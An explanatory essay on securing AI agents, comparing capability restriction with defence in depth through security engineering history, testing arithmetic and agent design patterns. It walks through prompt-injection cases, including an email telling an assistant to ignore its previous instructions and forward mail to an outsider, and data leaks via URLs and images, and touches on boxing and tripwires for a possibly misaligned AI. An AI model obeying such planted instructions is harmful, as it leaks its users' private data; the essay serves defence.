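# Restricting what an AI system can do as a security strategy, compared with defence in depth

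## What capability restriction and defence in depth mean

Capability restriction means reducing what an AI system can do to make it safer. Developers may keep dangerous knowledge out of a language model, withhold tools from it, cut it off from the internet, or limit the files and accounts it can reach. Defence in depth means using several different safeguards so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm. Both ideas are older than modern AI.

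Restriction is appealing because it seems to offer certainty. If a system cannot send email, nobody can trick it into leaking a document by email. Defence in depth offers less certainty because it assumes that any safeguard may fail. The question is whether engineers can restrict a system enough to make all of it secure, as zero-defect engineering was meant to make software wholly correct, or whether restriction can only be one safeguard among several.

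Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called security a "negative kind of requirement". The goal is to prevent all unauthorised use, and proving that a system meets it requires showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat. They sorted violations into three kinds: an intruder reads information, changes it, or stops a legitimate user from using it. Taking away email prevents some cases of unauthorised reading but does nothing about sabotage, and the secret document may still be sent out by another route, such as a web form. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that designers who concentrate only on protection mechanisms, especially ones that no attacker could logically defeat, may come to trust the whole system too much.

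### Ability and authority

An AI system may be unable to do something harmful because it lacks the ability, meaning it does not know how, or because it lacks the authority, meaning it does not have permission to reach or change the tools, data, accounts or networks it would need. A model that has learned to break into servers keeps that ability on a machine with no network connection, but it has no authority to use it there. A program with permission to delete a company's archive has that authority even if the model controlling it is barely competent, and incompetence may make it more dangerous.

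Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for a flight. The airline might withhold the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. This limits the reservation agents' authority rather than their ability, since they could presumably work the printer.

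"Capability restriction" covers both restricting a system's authority and restricting a model's abilities, which require different methods. An engineer can list a system's accounts and tools and revoke any of them. Nobody can list a model's abilities as confidently, because they are encoded in billions of learned parameters and may appear only when someone asks the right question.

The word "capability" has different meanings in AI research and computer security, which can mislead people who read both. AI researchers generally use it to mean ability. In computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use a particular object, such as a file. A capability in this sense gives a program authority, regardless of how clever the program is.

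### Where the ideas come from

The oldest rule for restricting authority is least privilege, which gives a program only the authority its task needs. Seamons, in slides for a university security course, traces the original wording to a 1974 article by Saltzer. The rule became widely known as one of the eight design principles in the 1975 paper. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005) reprints the relevant passage, which gives two reasons for the rule. It limits the damage from an accident or error, and it reduces the number of interactions among privileged programs, which makes improper uses of privilege less likely. The passage does not claim that least privilege prevents all failures.

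Defence in depth began as a military strategy. *Defense in Depth*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, starts with the French and German armies of the First World War, which built deep systems of connected trenches so that an enemy who broke through the front line would meet a second line behind it. During the Second World War, those responsible for safety at the plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, borrowed the military language. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and power, and a last-resort shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear work in 1958, also at Hanford. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

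After the war, the Commission's safety committees sorted these defences into features that made a reactor inherently safe, physical barriers such as containment buildings, and active systems for shutdown and cooling. Experts disagreed about how much weight each deserved. Inherently safe features are the closest equivalent in reactor engineering to capability restriction, because they rely on the reactor's own physical properties and work without anything having to switch on. The committees treated them as one category of defence alongside the others.

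*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out the mature form of the idea in five levels. Conservative design and good construction prevent abnormal operation. Control and surveillance systems catch it if it occurs. Engineered safety features deal with the accidents that the designers planned for, accident management limits severe accidents that go beyond the plan, and emergency response outside the plant reduces the harm from any radioactive release. Each level is needed when the one before it fails. Prevention has priority because a plant generally becomes less predictable once it has left its normal state. A failure at one level must not spread to the next, and the advisory group says a key condition for this is that the levels are independent. The group also says that having several levels does not justify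 running a plant with one of them missing.

Computer security adopted the term later. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes defence in depth as the most prominent of the few principles that practitioners have added to the 1975 list. The idea does not transfer perfectly from reactors, because attackers, unlike pumps and valves, look for the weakest point in a system. This makes it harder to calculate how much protection several layers provide together.

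In the theory of advanced AI, restriction is called capability control, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom was concerned about an AI far more intelligent than people. According to a summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he divided the possible remedies into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which gives it goals that serve human interests. Either would have to be in place before the AI reached superintelligence, because afterwards it might be impossible to constrain.

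*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists the main methods of capability control. Boxing minimises the AI's contact with the outside world, which restricts its authority. Stunting limits its intellectual faculties or its information, which mainly restricts its ability. Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation is in its interest, and tripwires are hidden tests that shut it down if it crosses some boundary. Incentives and tripwires don't remove any ability or authority in advance, so they count here as further safeguards.

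Bostrom saw limits to these methods. An AI has to interact with the world to be useful, a strong one may infer a great deal from very little information, and it is hard to stunt a system enough to make it safe while leaving it useful. The guide's notes also raise the worry that a controlled AI may be overtaken by an uncontrolled one built by someone less careful. They add that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or at least help people reach a more stable situation.

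### How an agent works

Much of the current argument about restriction concerns a more modest kind of system, the agent, which is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. In the loop described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), an application sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model responds with either an answer or a request to call a tool, in a format the application can recognise. If the model requests a tool call, the application makes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. Because the model only generates text, and ordinary software carries out or blocks each tool call, a restriction of authority can take effect when the software handles the call.

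An office assistant of this kind might be able to read its user's email and shared files, browse the web and send email. The user asks it to summarise the recent messages about Project X and send the summary to a manager. One of those messages comes from an attacker and, in Costa and colleagues' version of the example, tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address.

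The assistant first requests a search of the mailbox, and the application returns the matching messages, including the attacker's. The application then joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the full text of the emails into a single string and feeds it to the model. If the model outputs a request to send the top email to the attacker, and the application complies, the attacker receives the information in that email. The attacker needs no password, because the assistant can already find and forward messages, and the user has authorised it, for a good reason, to send them anywhere.

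### Why planted instructions work

This attack is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, against its user's wishes. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares it to telephone networks that carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, so that the right whistle could act as a command. In the 1980s, a new standard, Signaling System 7, solved this by moving the commands to a separate channel. SQL injection is a similar flaw in databases, where an attacker types database commands into a form that expects something else, such as a name. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database never treats the user's input as an instruction.

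Language models make no inherent distinction between data and instructions, as David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text before it. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party can manipulate into using them on its behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that the weakness may never be fully mitigated in language models.

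Developers do try to draw a boundary. They wrap each part of the text in a tag that marks its source, such as the user or a tool, and train models to give some sources priority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these tags. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, using identical passages in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. When they applied the classifiers to text whose tag and style disagreed, style had more effect than the tag. Text that sounded like a user registered mostly as user text even when it was tagged as the output of a tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. Such measurements require access to a model's internals,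 so they are direct evidence only about models that researchers can inspect this way, but they fit David C's account well.

A flat ban on acting on anything in retrieved content would prevent many agents from doing their work. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that is asked to summarise an issue on a software project's website, finds that the issue depends on another one, and sensibly reads that as well. Documentation for a tool likewise has to influence how the agent uses the tool. Whether a change of course is harmful depends on the source of the content that prompted it and on how far it departs from the task, and the model cannot reliably identify that source.

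OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective prompt injection attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible lies. One example from 2025 posed as a routine follow-up about restructuring materials and told the assistant it had full authorisation to process employee data. It worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) describes a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and failed to make it reveal a secret. If those emails were a fair sample of attacks, the true success rate would probably be below one in 2,000. They may not have been, because a determined attacker can keep refining one approach. Even at a low success rate, an assistant that handles thousands of messages a day gives attackers many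 chances.

Training a model to ignore planted instructions is a probabilistic safeguard. It usually works, but whether it does depends on the input. A rule in ordinary code that blocks email to outside addresses is deterministic because it gives the same result every time its conditions are met. David C advises designers to put more weight on deterministic safeguards, and to consider not using a language model where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

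### Three sources of harm

The attacker in the Project X case is an outsider, neither the user nor the developer, who reaches the assistant only through what it reads. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most constrained position for an attacker but a highly realistic one. Outsiders can also do damage without giving the assistant any instructions. If a message contains false progress figures, the assistant may pass them on to the manager, and no limit on where it sends email will prevent that.

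The user can also cause harm. An employee might tell the assistant to collect salary records from the shared files and send them to a competitor. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication in protecting a shared computer was that the intruder may be "an otherwise legitimate user."

Finally, the model may cause harm on its own. Costa and colleagues note that models misread requests and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy, so the assistant might send a confidential summary to the wrong person by mistake. Bostrom worried about a more serious case, in which training leaves a model with a misaligned aim, meaning one its developers did not intend.

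A restriction on authority need not distinguish between these cases. If the application allows email only to the manager's address, it will block a message to anyone else, whether the cause is an attacker, a dishonest employee or a mistake. Other defences cover fewer cases. Costa and colleagues, for example, assume in their design that the user's own messages are trustworthy, which is reasonable against planted instructions but does not address the dishonest employee. Limits on authority, however, do not prevent harm that comes from a model's answer alone. If a user asks how to make a weapon, the model can give a dangerous answer without any tools. Protection then depends on what the model knows, whether it will answer, and who is allowed to ask.

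## Choosing a standard: zero defects or an accepted rate of failure

Anyone who has to secure an AI system, or judge a claim that one is secure, needs a standard. The standard can be that a given harm must never happen, or that it may happen at a stated rate low enough to accept. Manufacturers and programmers faced the same choice for decades, and their records show how close they came to zero defects and what that required.

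### Zero defects in the factory

The first Zero Defects programme began in 1962 at the Martin Company's plant in Orlando, Florida, which built the Pershing missile for the US Army. During the Second World War, according to Lockheed Martin's *Zero Defects* (2018), aircraft makers had tolerated minor defects to keep production moving, because mechanics could correct them during routine maintenance. Mechanics could not do the same for a missile after launch. Philip Crosby, the Pershing's quality control manager, set out four principles: quality means conformance to requirements, preventing defects is better than finding and correcting them, the standard is zero defects, and quality is measured by the money lost when work does not conform.

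Much of the programme consisted of motivating people. Miller (1970), in *An Analysis of Zero Defects Programs and Employee Motivation*, describes managers who set clear standards, asked each worker to aim for error-free work, invited reports of anything likely to cause errors, and recognised those who helped prevent them. The Martin Company reported 54% fewer defects in the first two years, and a naval shipyard reported a fall from 43.8 errors a week to 13.2. Both improvements were large, but neither organisation eliminated errors. The figures are also self-reported, and Miller could find no published long-run results.

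In a survey at Goodyear Aerospace, production workers rated the programme's value at 6.4 out of ten on average, while research staff rated it at 2.6. Miller concluded that such programmes may be more effective in highly structured jobs. That fits Crosby's first principle, since a worker who drills holes to a drawing can check whether a part conforms, but a researcher often has no specification to check against.

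Crosby held to the zero-defects standard for the rest of his career. In The Christian Science Monitor's *He thought he was wrong once, but he was mistaken* (1987), he argues that managers encourage defective products by setting "acceptable levels" of defects, and that expecting errors is self-fulfilling. He may well have been right about how people respond to an allowance for mistakes, but his argument does not show that anyone can reach zero defects, or could tell if they had.

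### Cleanroom software

In the 1980s, engineers at IBM brought the same priority, prevention before correction, to programming. The method in *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) starts from an exact specification of what a program must do and an estimate of how often users will use each function. Developers write the program in increments, typically of 5,000 to 15,000 lines, and check each step of the design by mathematical argument, without running the code. If a program looks hard to verify, they simplify it.

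A separate team then runs the increment for the first time, using test cases that reflect the expected pattern of use. The team uses the failures to estimate the mean time to failure, the average running time before something goes wrong. The estimate is M × R^c, where M is the initial mean time to failure, c is the number of corrections, and R is the factor by which each correction multiplies that time. If a program starts at 10 hours and each correction adds 10%, the estimate after 20 corrections is about 67 hours. If the result is too low, the developers take the increment back and change how they work.

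Cleanroom teams found more than 90% of defects before the first execution, compared with the usual 60%. *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* (Linger, 1993) collects results from projects totalling over half a million lines of code. From first execution onward, testers found an average of 3.3 errors per thousand lines, compared with a typical 30 to 50 in traditional software. Most of this evidence comes from projects run by IBM or its partners, although Mills and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment with student teams that favoured Cleanroom on programs of 1,000 to 2,000 lines.

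A few small programs had no errors in testing. One, a 600-line piece of IBM system software, passed 130 tests without a failure, but people had to change its specification when they used it in another environment. The code had met its original specification, so checking it against that specification could not have revealed the need for a change.

Despite the title of the paper, Linger concedes that nobody can know for certain that a software product has zero defects. He claims instead that Cleanroom software has zero defects "with high probability".

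Mills and colleagues also thought that counting errors was misleading, because users experience failures, and errors differ enormously in how often they cause one. In stable IBM products, some errors caused a failure every 18 months and others less than once in 5,000 years. An engineer could remove more than 60% of the errors and reduce the failure rate by less than 3%. Most of the remaining errors hardly matter for ordinary reliability, but they can matter for security, because an attacker who learns of an error that would cause a failure once in 5,000 years of normal use can trigger it deliberately the same day.

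### The Space Shuttle

The best-known attempt at perfect software was the program that flew the Space Shuttle. In 1996, its latest three versions, each 420,000 lines long, had one known error each, and the latest eleven had 17 in total. Fishman estimates in *They Write the Right Stuff* that commercial programs of similar complexity would have had 5,000 errors.

The group that wrote the Shuttle's software agreed on every detail with NASA before coding. An upgrade for satellite navigation changed 6,366 lines and needed 2,500 pages of specifications. Programmers and testers reported to different managers and competed to find errors. After each error, the group also looked for what had let it through and for similar errors elsewhere. When a rounding error stopped the Shuttle's robot arm in a training simulation, the group searched the program and found eight similar calculations. Seven were harmless,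 but the eighth could have interrupted the main antenna's link with the ground.

This took about 260 people and $35 million a year, or roughly $83 a year for each line of code. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) puts the whole development and assurance process, including the work of other contractors and NASA itself, at about $100 million a year.

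Fishman calls the Space Shuttle's software "bug-free". Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, rejects such descriptions in *Learning from the Past to Face the Risks of Today*, published in Communications of the ACM, though she regards the program as a remarkable achievement and better than most software today. No software error destroyed a Shuttle, but some nearly caused NASA to lose expensive hardware. Astronauts or Mission Control could usually recover by hand.

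The low counts also covered only the errors found so far. Orr (2015), a former member of the verification team, reports in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* that the software still contained over 300 undiscovered errors when the Challenger was lost in January 1986, after almost five years of flights. Engineers found them over the following 25 years, and some could have killed a crew in rare circumstances. By one of the last missions, NASA put the risk of a catastrophic software error during ascent at 1 in 4,400, compared with an overall risk of 1 in 90 of losing the vehicle and its crew.

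One of the most serious errors appeared in September 1981, when astronauts training for the second flight were rehearsing an emergency landing in Spain after the failure of all three main engines. The third engine failed about a second after the second, which interrupted a routine before it had finished setting up. The program jumped into unrelated code, and all four main computers froze. The four were meant as backups for one another if hardware failed, but they ran identical software and so had the same error, which had also been present on the first mission. A fifth computer with different software took over successfully.

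The people who came closest to zero defects aimed for zero, but they also estimated the rate they had actually achieved and kept a backup and a human crew in case the software failed. Crosby's objection to acceptable levels applies to adopting a failure rate as a target, not to measuring one.

The National Research Council's 1993 assessment found two gaps in contractors' inspections that matter for anyone borrowing the Shuttle's methods. Contractors paid little attention to abnormal conditions, such as crew mistakes and hardware failures. They also compared the code with its requirements but generally did not check whether the requirements were right. In 1992 a mismatch in numerical precision stopped a routine from working during a satellite rescue, and the crew nearly had to abandon the attempt. The Council traced the fault to erroneous requirements.

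### Why testing cannot establish near-perfection

A developer without the Shuttle's budget might hope to test a system until the remaining risk is negligible. Suppose that a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and that testers draw inputs at random from the same population. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To have 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p, the testers need enough tests to bring that probability down to 5%:

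(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

For small p, this gives n ≈ ln(20)/p, or about 3/p. Showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million, or about 4.7 million if the system fails once during testing. The same calculation gave the bound of one in 2,000 for the assistant that withstood about 6,000 hostile emails.

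Safety-critical systems often have targets far beyond this. Littlewood and Strigini recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that a requirement for fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour first prompted their work on the problem. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating that would take three billion hours of failure-free running, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than three centuries. In their original paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), they note that developers of software for the most critical roles do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets such requirements.

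Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), conclude that statistical methods cannot feasibly establish life-critical reliability, even with two techniques that might seem to avoid the arithmetic. One is to extrapolate from the trend as engineers correct errors, as the Cleanroom formula does, but this still needs excessive testing. The other is to run several separately written versions of a program and let them outvote a faulty one, which depends on the assumption that the versions fail independently.

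The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes the Shuttle programme's alternative of judging the process as well as the product. If a group keeps its process stable and has detailed records of its past errors, it can predict the quality of the next version. The Shuttle group had about 15 years of such records for one program. AI developers seldom have anything comparable, because they change their models, training data and training methods from one release to the next.

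AI systems also break the assumptions behind the 3/p rule. The rule assumes that the system stays the same, so tests of one version of a model don't count towards the next. It also assumes that the tests resemble the inputs the system will meet. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works, rather than choosing inputs at random. Three million ordinary emails might include none like the one this attacker eventually writes.

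### Removing a whole class of error

A more practical approach has been to make particular kinds of error impossible. Cleanroom did some of this by having developers build programs from a few basic control structures and give up the "goto" command, which lets a program jump to an arbitrary point in its own code. Developers had less freedom, but their programs were much easier to verify. Parameterised queries similarly rule out SQL injection. Mathematical proof can go further, and researchers have used it to verify entire programs such as the seL4 operating-system kernel.

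The most important current example is memory safety. In languages such as C and C++, the programmer has to keep track of which parts of the computer's memory are in use. If a program releases a piece of memory and later uses it again by mistake, an error called use-after-free, an attacker may be able to put something else there in the meantime and take control. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects ordinary code that could do this, so nobody has to find such errors one by one. A programmer can make the mistake only by deliberately switching off the check.

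The guarantee covers only a class of error. A memory-safe program can still send a file to the wrong person because its author misunderstood who was allowed to see it. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April 2026, says that Rust deals with only certain, very common, classes of vulnerability. It also says that the makers of the Firefox browser, who were early adopters of Rust, cannot stop everything to rewrite decades of C++ code.

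### Mozilla's case that defects are finite

Mozilla's article is the strongest recent argument that defenders might be able to eliminate zero-days, which are flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about them. Mozilla writes that for years the industry quietly accepted that bringing exploits to zero was unrealistic. Browser makers instead tried to make attacks so expensive that only organisations with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and even those organisations would hesitate to use them on minor targets.

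Defence in depth was part of that strategy. Firefox runs each website in its own sandbox, a process with restricted access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who finds an error in the code that displays web pages then needs a second error to escape from the sandbox, and some attackers do combine the two. Mozilla also used fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software many unusual inputs, but fuzzing tests some parts of the code better than others. Expert researchers found further errors by reading the code and reasoning about it, but this was slow and few people could do it.

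In early 2026 AI models began to do this work. Firefox 148 included fixes for 22 security flaws that Mozilla had found with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 that it had found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations. Mozilla writes that in 2025 a single such flaw would have been a red alert. Mozilla has found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find and the model cannot.

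According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, the official security advisory for Firefox 150 has only 41 entries, including three that each combine several memory-safety bugs. The 271 bugs are individual defects in the code, so that total is not comparable with counts of advisory entries for earlier releases. The most dangerous included use-after-free errors, which Rust is meant to prevent.

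Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders are getting close to being able to find them all. It reasons that attackers used to have an advantage because only people could find some bugs, and an attacker could spend months looking for just one. If a machine can find all of these bugs easily, defenders can fix them first. Mozilla also does not expect entirely new kinds of vulnerability that humans cannot understand. An elite human researcher could have found every bug its engineers had seen, and they attribute this to Firefox's modular design, which lets people reason about whether each part is correct.

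Each release of Firefox contains a finite number of defects, but the new code in the next release brings new ones. Linger observed that older software products often reached a steady state in which programmers introduced errors as fast as they fixed them. The total can approach zero only if defenders find errors faster than developers create them and the fixes introduce few new ones. AI could plausibly make that possible, especially if it checks new code before release.

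The Firefox results do not yet show that the supply of vulnerabilities is running out. The second model found about twelve times as many as the first, so the first search missed most of them, and the second may have too. Better evidence would be a series of searches in which stronger and stronger models found fewer and fewer errors in the old code. Attackers can also use such models, so it matters whether they or the defenders get access first.

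Mozilla cautions in a footnote that as AI writes more software, codebases may grow beyond human comprehension, and their bugs may become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. It considers it essential to keep critical software comprehensible. Mozilla's optimism is about programs that people designed to be understood, which does not include trained language models.

### Where the analogy holds for AI

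Removing a tool from an agent closely resembles removing a class of error from a program. If the office assistant in the Project X example has no way to send email outside the company, no planted instruction can make it do so, however cleverly an attacker words it. Engineers can state the rule exactly, put it in ordinary code and check that code. They can reasonably demand zero violations of such a rule and treat any violation as a bug whose cause can be found and fixed. As with memory safety, the guarantee covers only what the rule prevents, which here is one route for a leak.

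Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that engineers can gain assurance about traditional software because they know exactly how it works. Engineers lack this knowledge of trained models, including the one inside the assistant, and should treat them as untrusted black boxes with external checks. Even specifying correct behaviour is hard for a general-purpose assistant. People may recognise a good summary of Project X when they see it, but nobody can write the equivalent of the Shuttle's specifications for every summary the assistant might produce. Crosby's definition of quality as conformance to requirements is therefore hard to apply.

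Developers also cannot correct a model's faults the way Mozilla corrects Firefox's. Bloomfield and Rushby write that training to suppress harmful outputs is bound to be imperfect because there are "huge numbers of individually rare defects". When the Shuttle group found the rounding error in the robot arm, it could search the program for every similar calculation. A developer who finds a prompt that misleads a model has no list of the other prompts that would exploit the same weakness. Further training may make the model resist many of them, but it also changes parameters the model uses for other tasks, so the developer has to test the model on those tasks again.

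This leaves a model in much the same position as the IBM products that went thousands of years between failures, except that some of the model's users are looking for failures. Training can remove the common faults and make the model very reliable for honest users, but an attacker needs only one of the rare faults that remain.

Some harms involve no defect. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a system's capabilities can be dangerous in the wrong hands, for example if the system helps someone make a biological weapon. A model that answers such a request accurately has done what the user asked, so making the model more reliable would make this problem worse.

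Bloomfield and Rushby also call aligning opaque AI systems an intractable problem, and urge engineers to stop pursuing it and instead build systems that use AI safely. Their short position paper reports no experiments, and the argument for external checks doesn't require such a strong conclusion. Training that makes a model fail less often is still useful, but developers lack a way to demonstrate that it has brought the failure rate to zero, or close to the levels that safety engineers ask for in aircraft.

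It therefore seems best to apply different standards to different parts of the same system. The standard can be zero defects for ordinary code that limits the model's authority. For the model's behaviour within that limit, someone has to choose an acceptable rate of failure, which Bloomfield and Rushby suggest deriving from the harms possible in the particular application.

Suppose the assistant reads 1,000 messages a day, ten of them contain an attack, and one attack in 2,000 succeeds. It will leak something about once every 200 days. If the company accepts one leak in ten years, the success rate has to be below about one in 36,500. By the 3/p rule, testers would need to try about 110,000 attacks without a success to be 95% confident of that, and the result would hold only for attacks like the ones they tried. If the application blocks email to outside addresses, the company does not need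 this estimate for leaks by email, because a successful attack on the model can no longer send anything out that way.

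## Deciding which tools and data an agent should go without

Banning an assistant from emailing outside addresses protects a company's secrets only if the assistant has no other way to send them out. A designer who wants a stronger guarantee has to list the harms that must not happen, trace every path to each one, note the authority each path needs, and remove at least one necessary element from every path.

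The office assistant in the Project X example could leak a private email to an outsider in at least three ways. It could email the text to the outsider. It could request a page on the outsider's website with the text in the page's address, because a website's owner can see every address that visitors request. Or it could put an image from that website in its answer, with the text in the image's address, so that the user's browser sends the text when it loads the image. Each path requires both access to the mailbox and a way to get the text to the outsider.

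In mathematics, a hitting set is a set that contains at least one element from every path. The smallest one here contains only the mailbox, but without the mailbox the assistant has nothing to summarise. Another contains outside email, live web requests and remote images, and although it is larger, the user loses less by going without it. The designer wants the set whose removal sacrifices the least useful work. Removing it is guaranteed to block every path only if the list of paths is complete.

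Developers are less likely to miss a path to harm if they review the agent's actions as well as the possible harms. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, recommends listing every action an agent can take and sorting the actions by the worst that could happen if the agent took them when it shouldn't. A list of the agent's accounts is not enough for this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it may take there.

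### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives a well-known short version of this analysis for data theft in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He warns that an attacker can easily steal private data from an agent that has access to it, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, and the external connection delivers the data to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

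The office assistant has all three. Its mailbox supplies two of them, because it holds private messages and anyone can send email to it. Willison also describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that combined all three in one tool. It could read public comments that an attacker might have written, open private code, and publish proposed changes. Users who add tools from several sources can create the same combination without noticing, even if each tool looks harmless.

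The ability to send data out is the hardest of the three to recognise, since loading an image or offering the user a link to click may be enough to leak data. It is also usually the best one to remove. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, judges that restricting it reduces an agent's usefulness the least.

Some developers hope to keep all three and rely on the model to resist attacks. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that none of 720 attack attempts had succeeded against three of its models running in a coding agent mode that automatically screens actions. By the 3/p rule, this supports a success rate below about one in 240 for similar attacks. That is a good result, but the safeguard is still probabilistic, whereas removing the agent's ability to send data out is deterministic.

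### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

An attacker who wants to delete a user's files needs no way to send data out, so the trifecta does not cover this harm. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third element to include it. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
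- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run unless a person approves its actions or the developer has some other reliable check on them.

Meta describes three ways to restrict an email assistant, each limiting one capability. To avoid untrusted input, the assistant can read only messages from trusted senders. To keep it away from private data, it might run in a test environment with no real mailbox. To limit outside communication, it can send email only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it could research something on the open web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. Any instructions it picked up on the web would still be in its context, but the agent could no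 longer send the data out.

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, for example inside a sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The reply makes the rule consistent, but its protection now depends largely on which systems are judged sensitive. A public forum may not be sensitive for the user, but an agent that fills it with spam harms other people, and Meta lists spam among the threats the rule does not address.

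Human approval is a weaker substitute for removing a property than the rule might suggest. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly. In an experiment that Anthropic published and Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. One request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. People may be more careful with a single email to a client than with one prompt among dozens, but a designer shouldn't treat requiring approval as equivalent to removing the agent's authority.

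### Six ways to limit what untrusted text can do

Removing a whole property is a blunt restriction. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs that let an agent handle untrusted text while limiting what the text can make it do. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so every design limits the agent's ability to perform arbitrary tasks.

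The action-selector pattern is the strictest. The model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions, such as fetching a link to a customer's last order, and never receives the result. Instructions planted in an email or web page can't affect the model because they never reach it. But the agent also can't read something and respond to it, so it could not write the Project X summary.

A plan-then-execute agent can read the results of its tool calls, but it must choose those calls beforehand. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add another tool call or change that address, though it can still alter the text of the email. The agent also cannot change its plan in response to what it reads, for example when one software issue turns out to depend on another. The choice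 of tools still matters, because planted text might get an agent that can only search for and move files to put sensitive ones on a public drive.

In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a program instead of a list of steps, which allows more complicated tasks. Untrusted data cannot rewrite the program while it runs, but it can still alter the text of an email. The model also has to write code in advance for the cases the program will encounter.

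The map-reduce pattern suits large collections of documents. A separate model examines each document and returns an answer too limited to carry instructions, such as yes or no. If the task is to collect this month's invoices, a malicious file can be mistaken for an invoice, but it cannot make the agent find other files and email them to an attacker. An agent built this way cannot do tasks that require comparing the full text of several untrusted documents. The dual LLM pattern gives tools only to a model that never sees untrusted text. Planted text therefore cannot determine which tools are called, but the model also cannot adapt its plan to the text's contents.

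Context minimisation deals with instructions in the user's own message. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to get a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database query, deletes the customer's message from the model's context, and then has the model write a reply from the results. This stops the added text from influencing the reply, but the model also loses any legitimate details that the query left out.

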